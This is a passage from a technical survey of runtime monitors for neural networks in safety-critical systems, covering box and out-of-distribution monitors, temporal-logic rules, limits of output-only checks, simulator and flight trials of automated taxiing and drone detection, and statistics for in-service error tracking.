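A single box drawn around all of a monitor's training points can contain a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) illustrates this with two neurons and five training points. In three of the points, the first neuron's value is between 0.1 and 0.2 and the second's is between 0.5 and 1.0. In the other two, the first is between 0.6 and 1.0 and the second is between 0.2 and 0.3. A single box runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first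 neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second, so the monitor would accept a new point at (0.9, 0.9), far from all five. With a separate box around each group, the monitor rejects that point. To measure the improvement, Wu and colleagues divide the large box into 25 equal cells. The two small boxes touch only seven of them, or 28%.

Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the internal values from images that the network got wrong. Their monitor accepts an output if its values fall only in boxes from correct decisions. It reports the output as uncertain if the values fall in boxes of both kinds, and rejects all other outputs. Many uncertain verdicts suggest that the boxes are too coarse or that the network does not separate easy cases from difficult ones.

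Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, who also ran the drone test, measured how well a simple version of Outside-the-Box detects errors in 54 scenarios with small photographs and images of house numbers (*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, 2022). On average, it raised an alarm for 75% of the network's errors, and 68% of its alarms were genuine. Because the scenarios included altered images and deliberate attacks, errors were much more common than they should be in service, where a smaller share of alarms would be genuine.

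In the same experiment, the team raised average recall to 77% simply by leaving out misclassified training images when building the boxes. Precision stayed at about 68%. One of the networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but the values from such images often lie far from the rest, which makes the boxes much larger. Cheng and colleagues had already left misclassified images out when they stored their activation patterns.

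### Out-of-distribution scores

Many monitors reduce an input to a single score of how unfamiliar it is and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. SMIRK's supervisor, which measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds an image, is one of these. Others use values that the network calculates anyway. A classifier first gives each class a raw score $z_i$, then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, a step called softmax. Common choices for the monitor's score are:

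- *Maximum softmax probability.* The monitor takes the probability of the most likely class. A low value triggers the alarm.
- *Energy.* The monitor calculates $\ln \sum_i e^{z_i}$ from the raw scores. Again, a low value triggers the alarm.
- *Mahalanobis distance.* The monitor measures how far the network's internal values lie from the average for a class, relative to how much they vary in training.

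The choice between probability and energy can change which inputs a monitor rejects. If the raw scores for three classes are 10, 1 and 0, the most likely class has a probability of 99.98% and the energy is 10.0. If the scores are 4, −5 and −6, the probability is the same but the energy is 4.0. A monitor based on probability would treat the two inputs alike, while an energy monitor with a threshold of 7 would reject the second.

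A monitor can also calculate its score from the image alone. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the runway monitor computes brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It fits a distribution to each of these over the training images, and rejects a new image if any value is among the most extreme, for example the outermost 1%. At that threshold, the four checks together would reject up to 4% of ordinary images.

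The runway system also has a monitor that checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD, and a box monitor for the network's last internal layer. Each monitor can detect problems that the others may miss. A position check cannot detect fog, because fog doesn't change the aircraft's position. Only about 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images in the public dataset the team used met the ODD. The team removed the rest so that the network would train only on images that match its expected operating conditions.

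### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

All these scores rest on the assumption that a network is right on familiar inputs and wrong on unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues tested that assumption by simulating a perfect detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, and counting how many of the network's errors it caught.

The experiments used three public datasets, each paired with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained objects from classes the network had never learned, three contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial inputs. With two networks for each pair, there were 54 scenarios.

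Even on the new classes, where every output must be wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios. The missed errors were on ordinary test images. The detector did worse on altered images and adversarial inputs, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

In one of the paper's examples, a network classified 93.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 80.4% after the team doubled their brightness. In a test with 10,000 photographs of each kind, the network would make 630 errors on the ordinary ones and 1,960 on the bright ones. Nobody can tell from the images alone whether the bright photographs should count as unfamiliar. If they do, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches the 1,960 errors, or 76% of the total, but also rejects 8,040 correct outputs. If they count as familiar, a perfect detector catches no errors.

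Monitors also rank differently on the two goals. Of the six monitors compared, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such lead at detecting unfamiliar images. For the monitors that needed a threshold, the team chose the best value for each test afterwards, which an engineer cannot do in service. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a 2024 study of how to choose thresholds, also scores monitors by the errors they reject, whether or not the input is familiar.

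In an earlier experiment, Guerin and colleagues trained a monitor on the internal values of a photograph classifier and tested it on a mixture that included images with altered lighting. Its safety gain was 0.074, its residual hazard 0.251 and its availability cost 0.154. Dividing the safety gain by the share of wrong outputs, and the availability cost by the share of correct ones, shows that the monitor rejected about 23% of each, which is no better than rejecting outputs at random.

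These experiments use small images and networks that are old by 2026 standards, so their percentages should not be applied to a modern runway detector. Later papers still draw the same distinction. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, reports that research has moved from detecting new categories towards detecting failures, but that few studies have examined such models under these conditions. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats the two tasks as complementary and proposes a classifier designed for both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) warns that measured performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar samples the researchers choose, and that many of these methods have no theoretical guarantee.

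*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's internal values contain the features on which its position estimate relies. If the features are missing, the system should discard the estimate, even if the image looks normal and the network is confident. This check is closer to the cause of an error than a general score of how unfamiliar the input is. But the network could represent the runway's features correctly and still calculate the wrong position from them.

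### Redundant networks and sensors

Another way to detect errors is to obtain a second answer and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than their tolerances allow. For example, if two estimates of an aircraft's cross-track error are both within 0.5 metres of the truth, they can differ by at most 1 metre. If they differ by more, at least one is outside its tolerance, although the comparison does not show which. Both estimates can also be outside their tolerances without triggering the alarm, for instance if both are 3 metres off in the same direction.

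The value of a second answer therefore depends on how often the two sources fail together. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) measured this in *From Seeing to Reporting* for current vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models had to click on a named item in a screenshot, and a click outside the item counted as a miss. An alarm went off when two clicks were further apart than a set share of the screen.

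When the team ran GPT-6.1 a second time, the alarm caught 17% of the model's misses. A cheaper model from another source caught 61%, though it also flagged more items overall. Repeating the call helps little because a model tends to fail on the same objects each time. In an aircraft, repeating it should help even less, because a frozen network gives practically the same output for the same image.

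The different model still raised no alarm for 39% of the misses. Clicking on screenshots is very different from finding a runway, so neither figure is an estimate for aviation. An applicant would have to measure joint failures for its own pair of networks, in conditions where both are likely to perform poorly. For example, two cameras facing the same low sun may fail together even if different companies trained their networks.

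A single response sometimes contains two answers that can be compared. In one test image with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed all 173 correctly but gave totals by type that added up to 188. Comparing the list with the totals reveals that something is wrong and takes almost no computation. The comparison alone could not have shown that the list was correct, though, and it would have passed if the model had missed the same ten shapes in both.

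### Rules over several images

A moving object should not appear, vanish or change its type from one image to the next. Engineers can write such expectations as rules, and a monitor can check the network's detections against them. For example, a rule for a traffic detector might require that if the network identifies a tracked object as an aircraft with confidence above 0.7, it does so again with confidence above 0.5 in each of the next five images.

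Timed quality temporal logic, which Adel Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, expresses this exactly. The rule becomes

$$\Box\, x.\,\forall id@x,\; \big(C(x,id)=\text{aircraft} \wedge P(x,id)>0.7\big) \rightarrow$$

$$\Box\, y.\,\big((x<y \wedge y\leq x+5) \rightarrow (C(y,id)=\text{aircraft} \wedge P(y,id)>0.5)\big)$$

The box means "in this and every later image", $x$ and $y$ are image numbers, and $\forall id@x$ means "for every object in image $x$". $C$ is the class the network gives an object, and $P$ is the network's confidence. The metric temporal logic used for TaxiNet's 1.5-metre limit describes one signal over time, whereas this notation can also refer to individual objects and the network's confidence in them.

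If the confidence for one object is 0.82, 0.77, 0.64, 0.41, 0.70 and 0.74 in six consecutive images, the monitor reports a violation at the fourth image. Had the fourth value been 0.61, the monitor would have needed the sixth image to confirm that the rule held for the first.

The rule as written is probably too strict. If the network misses an aircraft in 7% of images, and the misses are independent, it will miss the aircraft in at least one of the next five images 30% of the time. Allowing one miss in five would reduce violations of the rule to about 4%. The rule also needs a tracker that identifies each aircraft consistently from image to image, and an exception for aircraft that leave the camera's view.

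Persistent errors satisfy the rule. If the network labels a traffic cone as an aircraft with confidence 0.8 in every image, the monitor finds no violation. An aircraft that the network never detects cannot trigger the rule.

Guerin and colleagues tested a simpler temporal check in a driving simulator. In the test scene, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its network detects a person in a danger zone ahead. The monitor also brakes if the image loses contrast or if detections in consecutive images are inconsistent, for example when a bounding box suddenly appears in front of the car. The team ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare.

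| Scoring method | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network errors in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On individual images, the monitor caught about 76% of the network's errors and rejected about 9% of its correct outputs. In simulated driving, it prevented half of the accidents but cut availability by 80%. A single alarm stops the car for the rest of the run, so even a modest false-alarm rate soon ends the run. The evidence for the safety benefit is weak because accidents occurred in only 15% of the runs, or about eight, and the simulated car could stop instantly.

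### Near past, present and near future

Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Monitoring of AI Models*, propose to combine checks over different periods. They argue that a well-designed system should survive one wrong output, because no single failure should cause an accident. A network that stays wrong for some time is more dangerous, since another part of the system may fail in the meantime. Their design has three parts, illustrated here with invented cross-track estimates and a limit of 1.5 metres:

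- Present-time monitoring checks the current value. An estimate of 1.6 metres raises an alarm.
- Near-past monitoring checks a window of recent values. Estimates that alternate between −0.8 and 0.8 metres all lie within the limit, but the oscillation may be an early sign of failure.
- Near-future monitoring extends the trend. After estimates of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 metres, a straight line reaches 1.7 metres two images later, so the alarm can come before the limit is broken.

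The checks can cover the network's inputs and internal values as well as its outputs. Looking ahead would give the fallback more time, but it would also cause false alarms whenever the aircraft was about to correct its course.

Kaakai and Raffi tested only present-time monitoring. At a Renault factory, a network helps an inspector judge photographs of welds on rear axles. A monitor rejects images that are too bright, too dark or too blurred, using limits found by altering images until the network's performance fell sharply. The French testing laboratory LNE independently evaluated the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor detected 90% to 100% of the images with medium or heavy disturbance, depending on the type of disturbance, but raised too many false alarms.

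LNE counted an alarm as correct if the image was disturbed, whether or not the network had judged the weld correctly. The high recall therefore measures how well the monitor detects disturbed images, not how many wrong verdicts on welds it would stop. The benefit of combining the three periods remains untested in this work.

### The limit of checks on outputs alone

A monitor that uses only a network's outputs cannot distinguish a correct output from an identical wrong one, whatever rule it applies. Suppose a traffic detector misses a distant helicopter and produces the same outputs as it would for an empty sky. If the monitor accepts those outputs 99% of the time when the sky is empty, it also accepts them 99% of the time when the helicopter is there.

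Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $P_0$ be the probabilities of all possible outputs in the world where the report is correct, and $P_1$ the probabilities in the world where it is wrong. For any acceptance rule, including one that makes random choices,

$$P_1(\text{accept}) \geq P_0(\text{accept}) - TV(P_0, P_1)$$

The total variation distance $TV$ is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two worlds. It is zero if every output is equally likely in both. If the network has at most a 0.5% chance of reporting the helicopter in each of ten images, regardless of its earlier reports, and the helicopter changes nothing else in the output, the distance is at most 5%. A rule that accepts 99% of correct reports must then accept at least 94% of the wrong ones.

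The theorem is stated for vision-language models, but its proof uses no property of them. It requires only a rule that uses nothing but outputs and two possible worlds that produce the same outputs, where the report is correct in one and wrong in the other. An aircraft's camera network meets these conditions whenever it consistently fails to detect something. Adding confidence values or a longer history of outputs does not help if those are also the same in both worlds.

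The 5% figure carries over less easily. An approaching helicopter grows in the image, so the network becomes more likely to detect it and the outputs in the two worlds begin to differ. The limit then applies only before detection, though the pilot may need those seconds to avoid a collision. A large aircraft might also change the rest of the output, for example by hiding another object.

Alarms can still be useful under the theorem, because an impossible jump or a disagreement between two networks can prove that something is wrong. But no such check can certify that a report is right by finding no fault.

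Monitors that examine the image or the network's internal values have more information, so the theorem does not cover them directly. But the same reasoning applies if both worlds produce the same image, as when cloud hides the helicopter. The limit does not apply to an independent measurement whose result differs between the two worlds. For example, a radar might detect the helicopter 95% of the time and give a false echo in an empty sky 1% of the time. A rule that accepts "no traffic" only when the radar also finds nothing would then accept 99% of the correct reports and 5% of the wrong ones.

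Engineers can also avoid the limit by assuming something that rules out one of the two worlds. For example, some methods assume that several classifiers' errors are only weakly related, and then estimate their accuracy from how often they agree, without any labels. The outputs cannot confirm this assumption, so engineers have to test it against known answers. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together far more often than expected by chance, which is a reason to test the assumption before relying on it.

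## Simulator and flight trials

Most experiments on monitors use stored images, which stay the same whatever the network outputs. In an aircraft, the controller steers by the output, so the output affects where the camera takes its next picture. Engineers call this a closed loop. A closed-loop trial, in a simulator or on a runway, shows whether the rest of the system corrects the network's errors or makes them worse.

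### How an error changes the aircraft's path

*SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for verifying networks by sampling, gives the controller for one version of TaxiNet:

$$\phi = -0.74p - 0.44\theta$$

Here $\phi$ is the steering angle, $p$ is the estimated cross-track error in metres and $\theta$ is the estimated heading error in degrees. The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second.

The effect of an error depends mostly on how long it lasts. Assume the camera takes ten images a second, $\phi$ is in degrees, and the aircraft's front and rear wheels are 5 metres apart. If the network is wrong by 3 metres in a single image, the controller steers about 2.2 degrees the wrong way for a tenth of a second, and the aircraft drifts about 3 centimetres from the line before later estimates bring it back. If the 3-metre error persists, the aircraft crosses Boeing's 1.5-metre limit after about six seconds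 and settles 3 metres from the line. The network's estimate of its distance from the line is then zero, so a monitor that checks only the estimate would detect no deviation.

A constant heading error also moves the aircraft sideways. With this controller, an error of 2.5 degrees leaves it almost 1.5 metres off the line, even if every position estimate is correct. The controller in the version of TaxiNet in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* also adds up past errors, which can correct for a constant steering fault but not for an error in the estimate itself.

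The *SAVER* trial started the aircraft 5 metres off the line, with its heading 10 degrees off, and added random noise to every pixel. After 100 metres of taxiing, the aircraft could not be relied on to be within 1 metre of the line 90% of the time. With exact estimates, and under the assumptions above, the same controller would have brought it to within 10 centimetres. Independent errors would mostly have cancelled over 20 seconds, so the noise probably shifted the estimates in a consistent direction.

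Errors can also grow, because if an aircraft drifts to a part of the runway that the training images did not cover, the network may make larger errors and the aircraft may drift further. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides the aircraft's position into discrete states, which makes the loop easier to analyse mathematically. The main difficulty is modelling the camera and the network, because images in service vary with light, weather and camera flaws.

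A trial can count bad outputs, violations of the permitted offset, or runway excursions, in which the aircraft leaves the runway. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) treats an offset violation as the hazard and an excursion as its possible consequence. The rates can differ widely. In the first TaxiNet tests by Fremont and colleagues, 44.8% of runs broke the relaxed 1.5-metre requirement, but only 9.1% left the runway.

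### NASA's centreline tracking

NASA researchers studied a system very similar to TaxiNet for an uncrewed aircraft. The system has a second controller that holds a low, constant speed. They ran all the trials in the flight simulator X-Plane, which also supplied the training images and true positions.

Each run down the runway takes about three minutes, so one simulator can complete at most 480 a day. Testing 20 values of each of four conditions in every combination would take 160,000 runs, or about 11 months. The team therefore used SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI), which builds a statistical model of where the system performs well and chooses the most informative runs:

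1. SYSAI selects a set of conditions, such as the aircraft's starting offset and heading.
2. The simulator completes the run and returns a result, for example the largest cross-track error.
3. SYSAI updates its model, a collection of decision trees that divide the conditions into regions and fit a simple formula in each. Disagreement between the trees indicates uncertainty.
4. SYSAI selects the next conditions, usually near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe runs.
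5. When the boundary is clear enough, SYSAI describes it with a simple shape, such as an ellipse, that a monitor can check quickly.

In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu varied the starting position and heading, and counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within a chosen distance of the centreline.

| Permitted distance | Successful runs |
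|---|---|
| 30 feet (9.1 metres) | Almost none |
| 40 feet (12.2 metres) | About half |
| 50 feet (15.2 metres) | All |

Even the strictest of these limits is six times as wide as Boeing's. The results are useful for finding weaknesses, but they do not estimate reliability in service, because SYSAI deliberately concentrates on difficult starting conditions. At 40 feet, for example, runs that started left of the centreline succeeded much more often than runs that started right of it. The difference could be due to a gap in the training images, the position of the camera or the design of the controller.

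*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, later compared two networks for the same task. One had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the line, and the other made large errors when the aircraft was far out on the opposite side. Both steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller compensated for their errors, so a test on stored images would have exaggerated the difference between them.

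The time of day mattered much more. The network in this test had been trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. It performed adequately in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway ahead. The system then effectively stopped working, according to He and Schumann.

### R2U2 and its rules

The findings from SYSAI become rules for R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit), an onboard monitor that reads the system's signals, here once a second. R2U2 can check rules in temporal logic and use a Bayesian network to calculate probabilities from several uncertain signs of a fault. The centreline study by He and colleagues did not use the probabilistic part, and the requirements in the later paper are thresholds and logical rules.

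| Purpose | Example of a rule | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the runway | The aircraft must not be far to the right and pointing further right for more than 10 seconds | The network's own estimates |
| Start correctly | The first estimates must agree with the navigation system | The network and navigation |
| Detect a faulty network | Estimates must not freeze or jump | The network's own estimates |
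| Detect poor steering | The aircraft must not weave or vibrate | The network's own estimates |
| Stay in suitable conditions | Operate only from 9 a.m. to 2.30 p.m. | The aircraft's clock |
| Handle a dirty lens | Change networks if dirt covers a critical part of the image | The camera image |

The first rule is partly circular because it relies on the network's own estimates. The navigation system is a second source of evidence, but He and Schumann do not treat its measurements as verified. The time limit is based on independent evidence, but it may be too late, since performance dropped after 2 p.m. and the rule allows another half hour.

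One rule in the earlier study covers heading:

$$\Box\big((|he| > 10^\circ)\; U_{[0,9\,\text{s}]}\; (|he| \leq 8^\circ)\big)$$

The symbol $U$ means that the first condition must hold until the second becomes true, in this case within nine seconds. He and his colleagues intended the formula to raise an alarm when a large heading error persists for more than about ten seconds. At 5 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off would move 8.7 metres sideways in that time, so the rule could not keep it within 1.5 metres of the line. Read strictly, the formula also triggers an immediate alarm at 9 degrees, because that value meets neither condition. Engineers therefore have to verify the monitor's rules as carefully as any other requirement.

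R2U2 adds an option to the usual runtime assurance architecture by letting the system switch between two networks when one breaks a rule, before it resorts to a conventional fallback. The first network steered better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image, while the second was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. The monitor's approval, He and Schumann argue, makes the second network safe to use even though nobody has assured it on its own. This is true only if SYSAI's map of good and bad conditions is correct, and the map comes entirely from X-Plane.

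He and Schumann do not state how many runs they completed, how often R2U2 raised an alarm, or how many departures from the runway it prevented. Their results therefore support the choice of rules much better than they support any claim about the monitor's benefit.

### TaxiNet without a monitor

Fremont and colleagues provide the best figures for an unmonitored network, based on 4,000 simulated runs with randomly chosen starting conditions. With that many runs, the 55.2% success rate has a margin of error of only about 1.5 percentage points.

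Besides early light, shadows and the runway intersection, cloud type affected the result, and its effect reversed during the day. At 8 a.m. the network did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did better under dark cloud, which hid the aircraft's shadow. A monitor with a single rule about cloud would therefore be wrong for part of the day.

With the better of the two retrained networks, the aircraft still left the runway in 0.6% of about 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each, or roughly 24 times in 33 hours of taxiing. That is far more often than even DAL D allows, which is about one failure in 1,000 hours. However, these runs could start up to 8 metres from the line and 30 degrees off course, which should be rare in service.

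### Deciding when to slow or stop

Cofer and his team at Collins added a monitor to TaxiNet that compares the aircraft's current position, and the position where it would stop if it braked, with the safety limits. Both positions come from the conventional estimates of cross-track error. The system also has a database of the runway and the aircraft's braking performance.

An early SLOW command can make a later HALT effective. Suppose the safety limit is 6 metres from the line, and the aircraft is 4 metres right of the line, pointing 10 degrees further right, and able to brake at 1 metre per second squared. At 5 metres per second, it needs 12.5 metres to stop and drifts another 2.2 metres sideways, which takes it past the limit. At half that speed, it needs only 3.1 metres and stops about 4.5 metres from the line.

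Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. The Collins system uses this check to decide when the network may resume after a SLOW or HALT. This is a sensible use of a weak indicator, since the conventional monitors can still catch a mistake.

The team also tested a network that was trained only on afternoon images and drove at noon. The monitor intervened both for this network and for the one trained only on morning images. Cofer's presentation does not report the number of runs or the rate of excursions, with or without the monitor. The 9.1% from Fremont's team cannot serve as the missing baseline because the networks and starting conditions were different.

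### Predicting failure from the conditions

The Berkeley group took another approach, in which a learning algorithm builds the monitor from simulated runs. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, suggest leaving out the camera image and the network's output altogether and using facts such as the weather and the time of day, which the aircraft can measure more reliably. The method has four steps:

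1. Simulate many runs, and keep only the data that would be available and trustworthy in service.
2. Cut each run into short, overlapping segments, so that the monitor does not depend on old events.
3. Label each segment according to whether the aircraft broke its requirement soon afterwards, for example by being more than 2.5 metres off the line for more than ten time steps.
4. Resolve cases in which identical segments have different labels, then train the monitor on the result.

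How far ahead the monitor has to predict depends on the fallback. If a pilot needs five seconds to take over, a segment should count as dangerous when a violation follows within five seconds.

The length of the segments also matters. Torfah and colleagues give the example of skid marks, where a small patch might cause a brief error from which the aircraft recovers, while a long stretch could cause enough consecutive errors to take it off the runway, so the monitor should respond only to long stretches. This is an illustration, however, and when Fremont's team placed a tyre mark on the simulated runway, it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet and they removed it from their tests.

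This kind of monitor avoids the circular check because a wrong estimate cannot influence it, but it cannot identify a failure whose cause is missing from its list of conditions.

### Boeing's trials at NASA Ames

In 2025, Boeing tested automatic taxiing with a real Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the system uses machine learning and that the tests were part of a joint project with EASA on how to regulate such systems. EASA (2025) listed the project, named BEACON, in the programme of its AI conference that August.

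Engineers in a trailer transcribed air traffic control's instructions and sent them to the aircraft. The crew accepted the instructions, then either taxied by hand or let the automatic system steer. Boeing described the site as pristine and recreated normal airport activity digitally. The camera therefore had little chance to photograph the vehicles, worn paint and other aircraft found at a busy airport.

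Boeing's engineers were still analysing the data when the company published its account in June 2025. The account does not give the number of runs or the error rates, or describe how the team measured the aircraft's true position. It shows that the system can steer a real aircraft with pilots supervising, but a certifier could not calculate a failure rate from it.

### DLR's flights with an ODD monitor

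The German Aerospace Center has published much more detail. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a network for detecting people on an air taxi's landing site. The tests used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. The flights took place at Cochstedt airport in the first week of October 2022.

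The ODD required an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of at most 10 metres per second and a camera within 10 degrees of vertical, all inside a geofence. The team based these limits on the available training data and engineering judgement. It flew the same route 12 times and deliberately broke the limits on half the flights.

| Flight | Altitude | Speed | Camera | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
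| 1, 2, 7 and 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Yes |
| 3 | 20 m, then 30 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Yes |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | No, too fast |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | No, too high |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | No, too low |
| 9 and 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45 degrees | No, wrong angle |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | No, too low and too fast |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical, with tape on the lens | Yes |

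For ground truth, the team selected 587 of the 6,993 recorded images at random and marked the mannequins by hand. A detection counted as correct if the network's box overlapped the hand-drawn box by at least half. Over all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Within the ODD, these figures rose to 87% and 96%.

The paper's figures suggest that at least four-fifths of the network's misses occurred outside the ODD, where the monitor should raise an alarm, although the paper does not compare alarms with misses directly. The labelled images contained 684 mannequins, of which the network missed about 335. If it found 87% of the mannequins inside the ODD and only 51% overall, at most about 400 were inside, and it missed at most about 55 of these. The share of misses outside the ODD is high partly because half of the flights deliberately broke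 the limits. The estimate does not show how many correct detections the monitor would have rejected.

The misses inside the ODD matter more for safety. The network overlooked about one mannequin in eight there, and a monitor of flight conditions has no basis for flagging these misses. Torens and colleagues point out that an air taxi could hover for a few seconds and examine many images, at up to 15 a second. That helps only if the network does not keep missing the same person.

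The evidence from inside the ODD is also more limited than the count of 587 images suggests. Flight 1 had no mannequins, the team aborted flight 7 after two minutes because of a power problem, and flight 12 had tape on the lens. Most of the useful images with a clean lens must therefore come from flights 2, 3 and 8, which covered one route with two arrangements of mannequins.

In a separate test, three layers of transparent tape blurred the picture without affecting altitude, speed or angle, so the ODD limits could not detect the fault. The system's second monitor, which measures properties of the image, recorded similar brightness, saturation and entropy with and without the tape, but very different amounts of visible edges. Blurred images scored no higher than 0.01 for edges and all other images scored at least 0.1, so a threshold between those values would have separated them. However,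 the team tested only this one strong blur and compared the values after the flights.

Position was easier to monitor. The system calculated it using satellite navigation, subtracted the terrain height to get the altitude, and correctly tracked the drone from one geofenced area to the next. The paper reports no independent survey of the drone's position, so an error in satellite navigation would have affected both the monitor and the recorded flight path.

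The monitor was not connected to the autopilot during these flights. In the team's design, it passes warnings to a pilot, who sees the camera picture and a count of images rejected in the last 30 seconds. The trial therefore measured the network and the flight conditions on a real aircraft but did not test closed-loop control.

### What simulated images leave out

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* lists conditions that an autonomous taxiing system should handle, including night, low visibility, rain and crosswind. The published trials cover only part of this list.

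| Trial | Source of the right answers | Number of runs | Conditions not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Simulator | Over 4,000 | Night, crosswind, light rain, other runways |
| He and Schumann | Simulator | Not given | No results for rain or crosswind |
| Cofer | Not given | Not given | Anything beyond two mismatches in lighting |
| Boeing | Not given | Not given | A busy airport |
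| Torens and colleagues | Labels added by hand | 12 flights | Night, bad weather, real people, a city |

The first row leaves out light rain. X-Plane appeared to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so Fremont's team excluded lower settings. Otherwise, the results would have included dry runs labelled as rain, and the network would have appeared to cope well with light rain.

A simulator draws shadows, paint and sky by fixed rules, and a network trained on its images may rely on details that real cameras do not record. Testing the network in the same simulator cannot reveal this. The improvement after retraining may also depend on such details, because both the new training images and the new tests came from X-Plane.

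The NASA and Berkeley teams both found that afternoon shadows disrupted the network. Their agreement makes a fault in one team's software a less likely explanation, but both used X-Plane, so neither has shown that a real shadow has the same effect. A failure in simulation is a good reason to test that condition on a runway, but a simulated run without failure is much weaker evidence that the real system is safe. An applicant could measure the difference between simulation and reality by driving a real aircraft along a surveyed route, recreating the route and lighting in the simulator, and comparing the network's errors on the paired images.

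### Comparison with the experiments on stored images

In the trials, as in the earlier experiments, an input's unfamiliarity was a poor predictor of whether the output would be wrong. NASA's network did better at noon than at the time of day when its training images were taken, and DLR's network missed mannequins in conditions it was designed for.

The trials also confirm that image scores do not predict what happens to the vehicle. NASA's controller made two flawed networks perform acceptably. In the simulated driving test by Guerin and colleagues, the vehicle did worse than expected from the image scores, because one false alarm was enough to end a run.

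The largest gap in the trial results is the lack of data on false alarms. He and Schumann let R2U2 ignore short violations because it would otherwise raise too many false alarms, but they do not report how many remained. The Collins demonstration and the DLR flights did not produce a false-alarm rate either, so the trials cannot be used to confirm or refute the high rates measured on stored images.

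## Records from systems in service

Once a network is in service, its manufacturer can collect far more images than any trial produces, but few of them come with a correct answer. A person who needs ten seconds per image would take 100 hours to label one hour of images recorded at ten per second. Manufacturers therefore estimate performance from whatever answers they can get, which may arrive months late or cover only certain cases.

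### Where the correct answers come from

The most dependable method is to label a random sample of the recorded outputs. This is slow when errors are rare, so engineers often prefer to label the outputs that triggered a monitor's alarm, where errors are more common. However, labelling only those outputs leaves out every error the monitor missed. Suppose a network produces 100,000 outputs, its monitor raises an alarm on 2,000 of them, and labelling shows that 500 of those are wrong. If the engineers also label 2,000 randomly chosen outputs from the other 98,000 and find ten wrong, they can estimate about 490 further errors, for a total of about 990. Because ten is a small count, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 700 to 1,400.

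A second sensor can automatically supply answers for checking the network, but the comparison hides any error that both sensors make. In a hospital, the reference is often the reading of a clinician who has already seen the network's result. Suppose 50 of 1,000 brain scans show a stroke and the network finds 45 of them. If the radiologist trusts the network and finds only two of the other five, the hospital records 47 strokes. The network appears to detect 96% of strokes, although it detects only 90%. The hospital may correct its records later if some of the three missed patients return with worse symptoms.

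An error is reported only if someone present recognises it and has a reason to report it, so incident reports undercount misses, such as an aircraft that neither PilotEye nor the pilot sees. Reports also don't show how much a system is used, so they can't give an error rate on their own. Ten reports a month could come from a poor system with few users or a very good one with many.

Manufacturers can also run a new network alongside the old one, giving it the same images but no control of the vehicle. To compare the two, engineers need to label only the images on which they disagree. Suppose the networks answer a yes-or-no question about 10,000 images and disagree on 150. If the new network is right on 100 of these and the old one on 50, the new network makes 50 fewer errors. But engineers do not label the images on which the networks agree, so they cannot count the errors that both make,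 and the error rate of each network remains unknown. The new network also receives images only from places to which the old one has steered the vehicle.

### Detecting a doubled miss rate

When labels arrive one at a time, engineers can use a cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Suppose a 1% miss rate is acceptable and the engineers want an alarm if it rises to 2%. The rule works as follows:

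1. Start with a score of zero.
2. Each time a label shows that the network detected its target, subtract 1, but never let the score fall below zero.
3. Each time a label shows a miss, add 68.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 345.

The weights come from how strongly each result favours the higher rate. A miss is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, and a detection is very slightly less likely:

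$$\frac{\ln(0.02/0.01)}{-\ln(0.98/0.99)} \approx \frac{0.693}{0.0102} \approx 68$$

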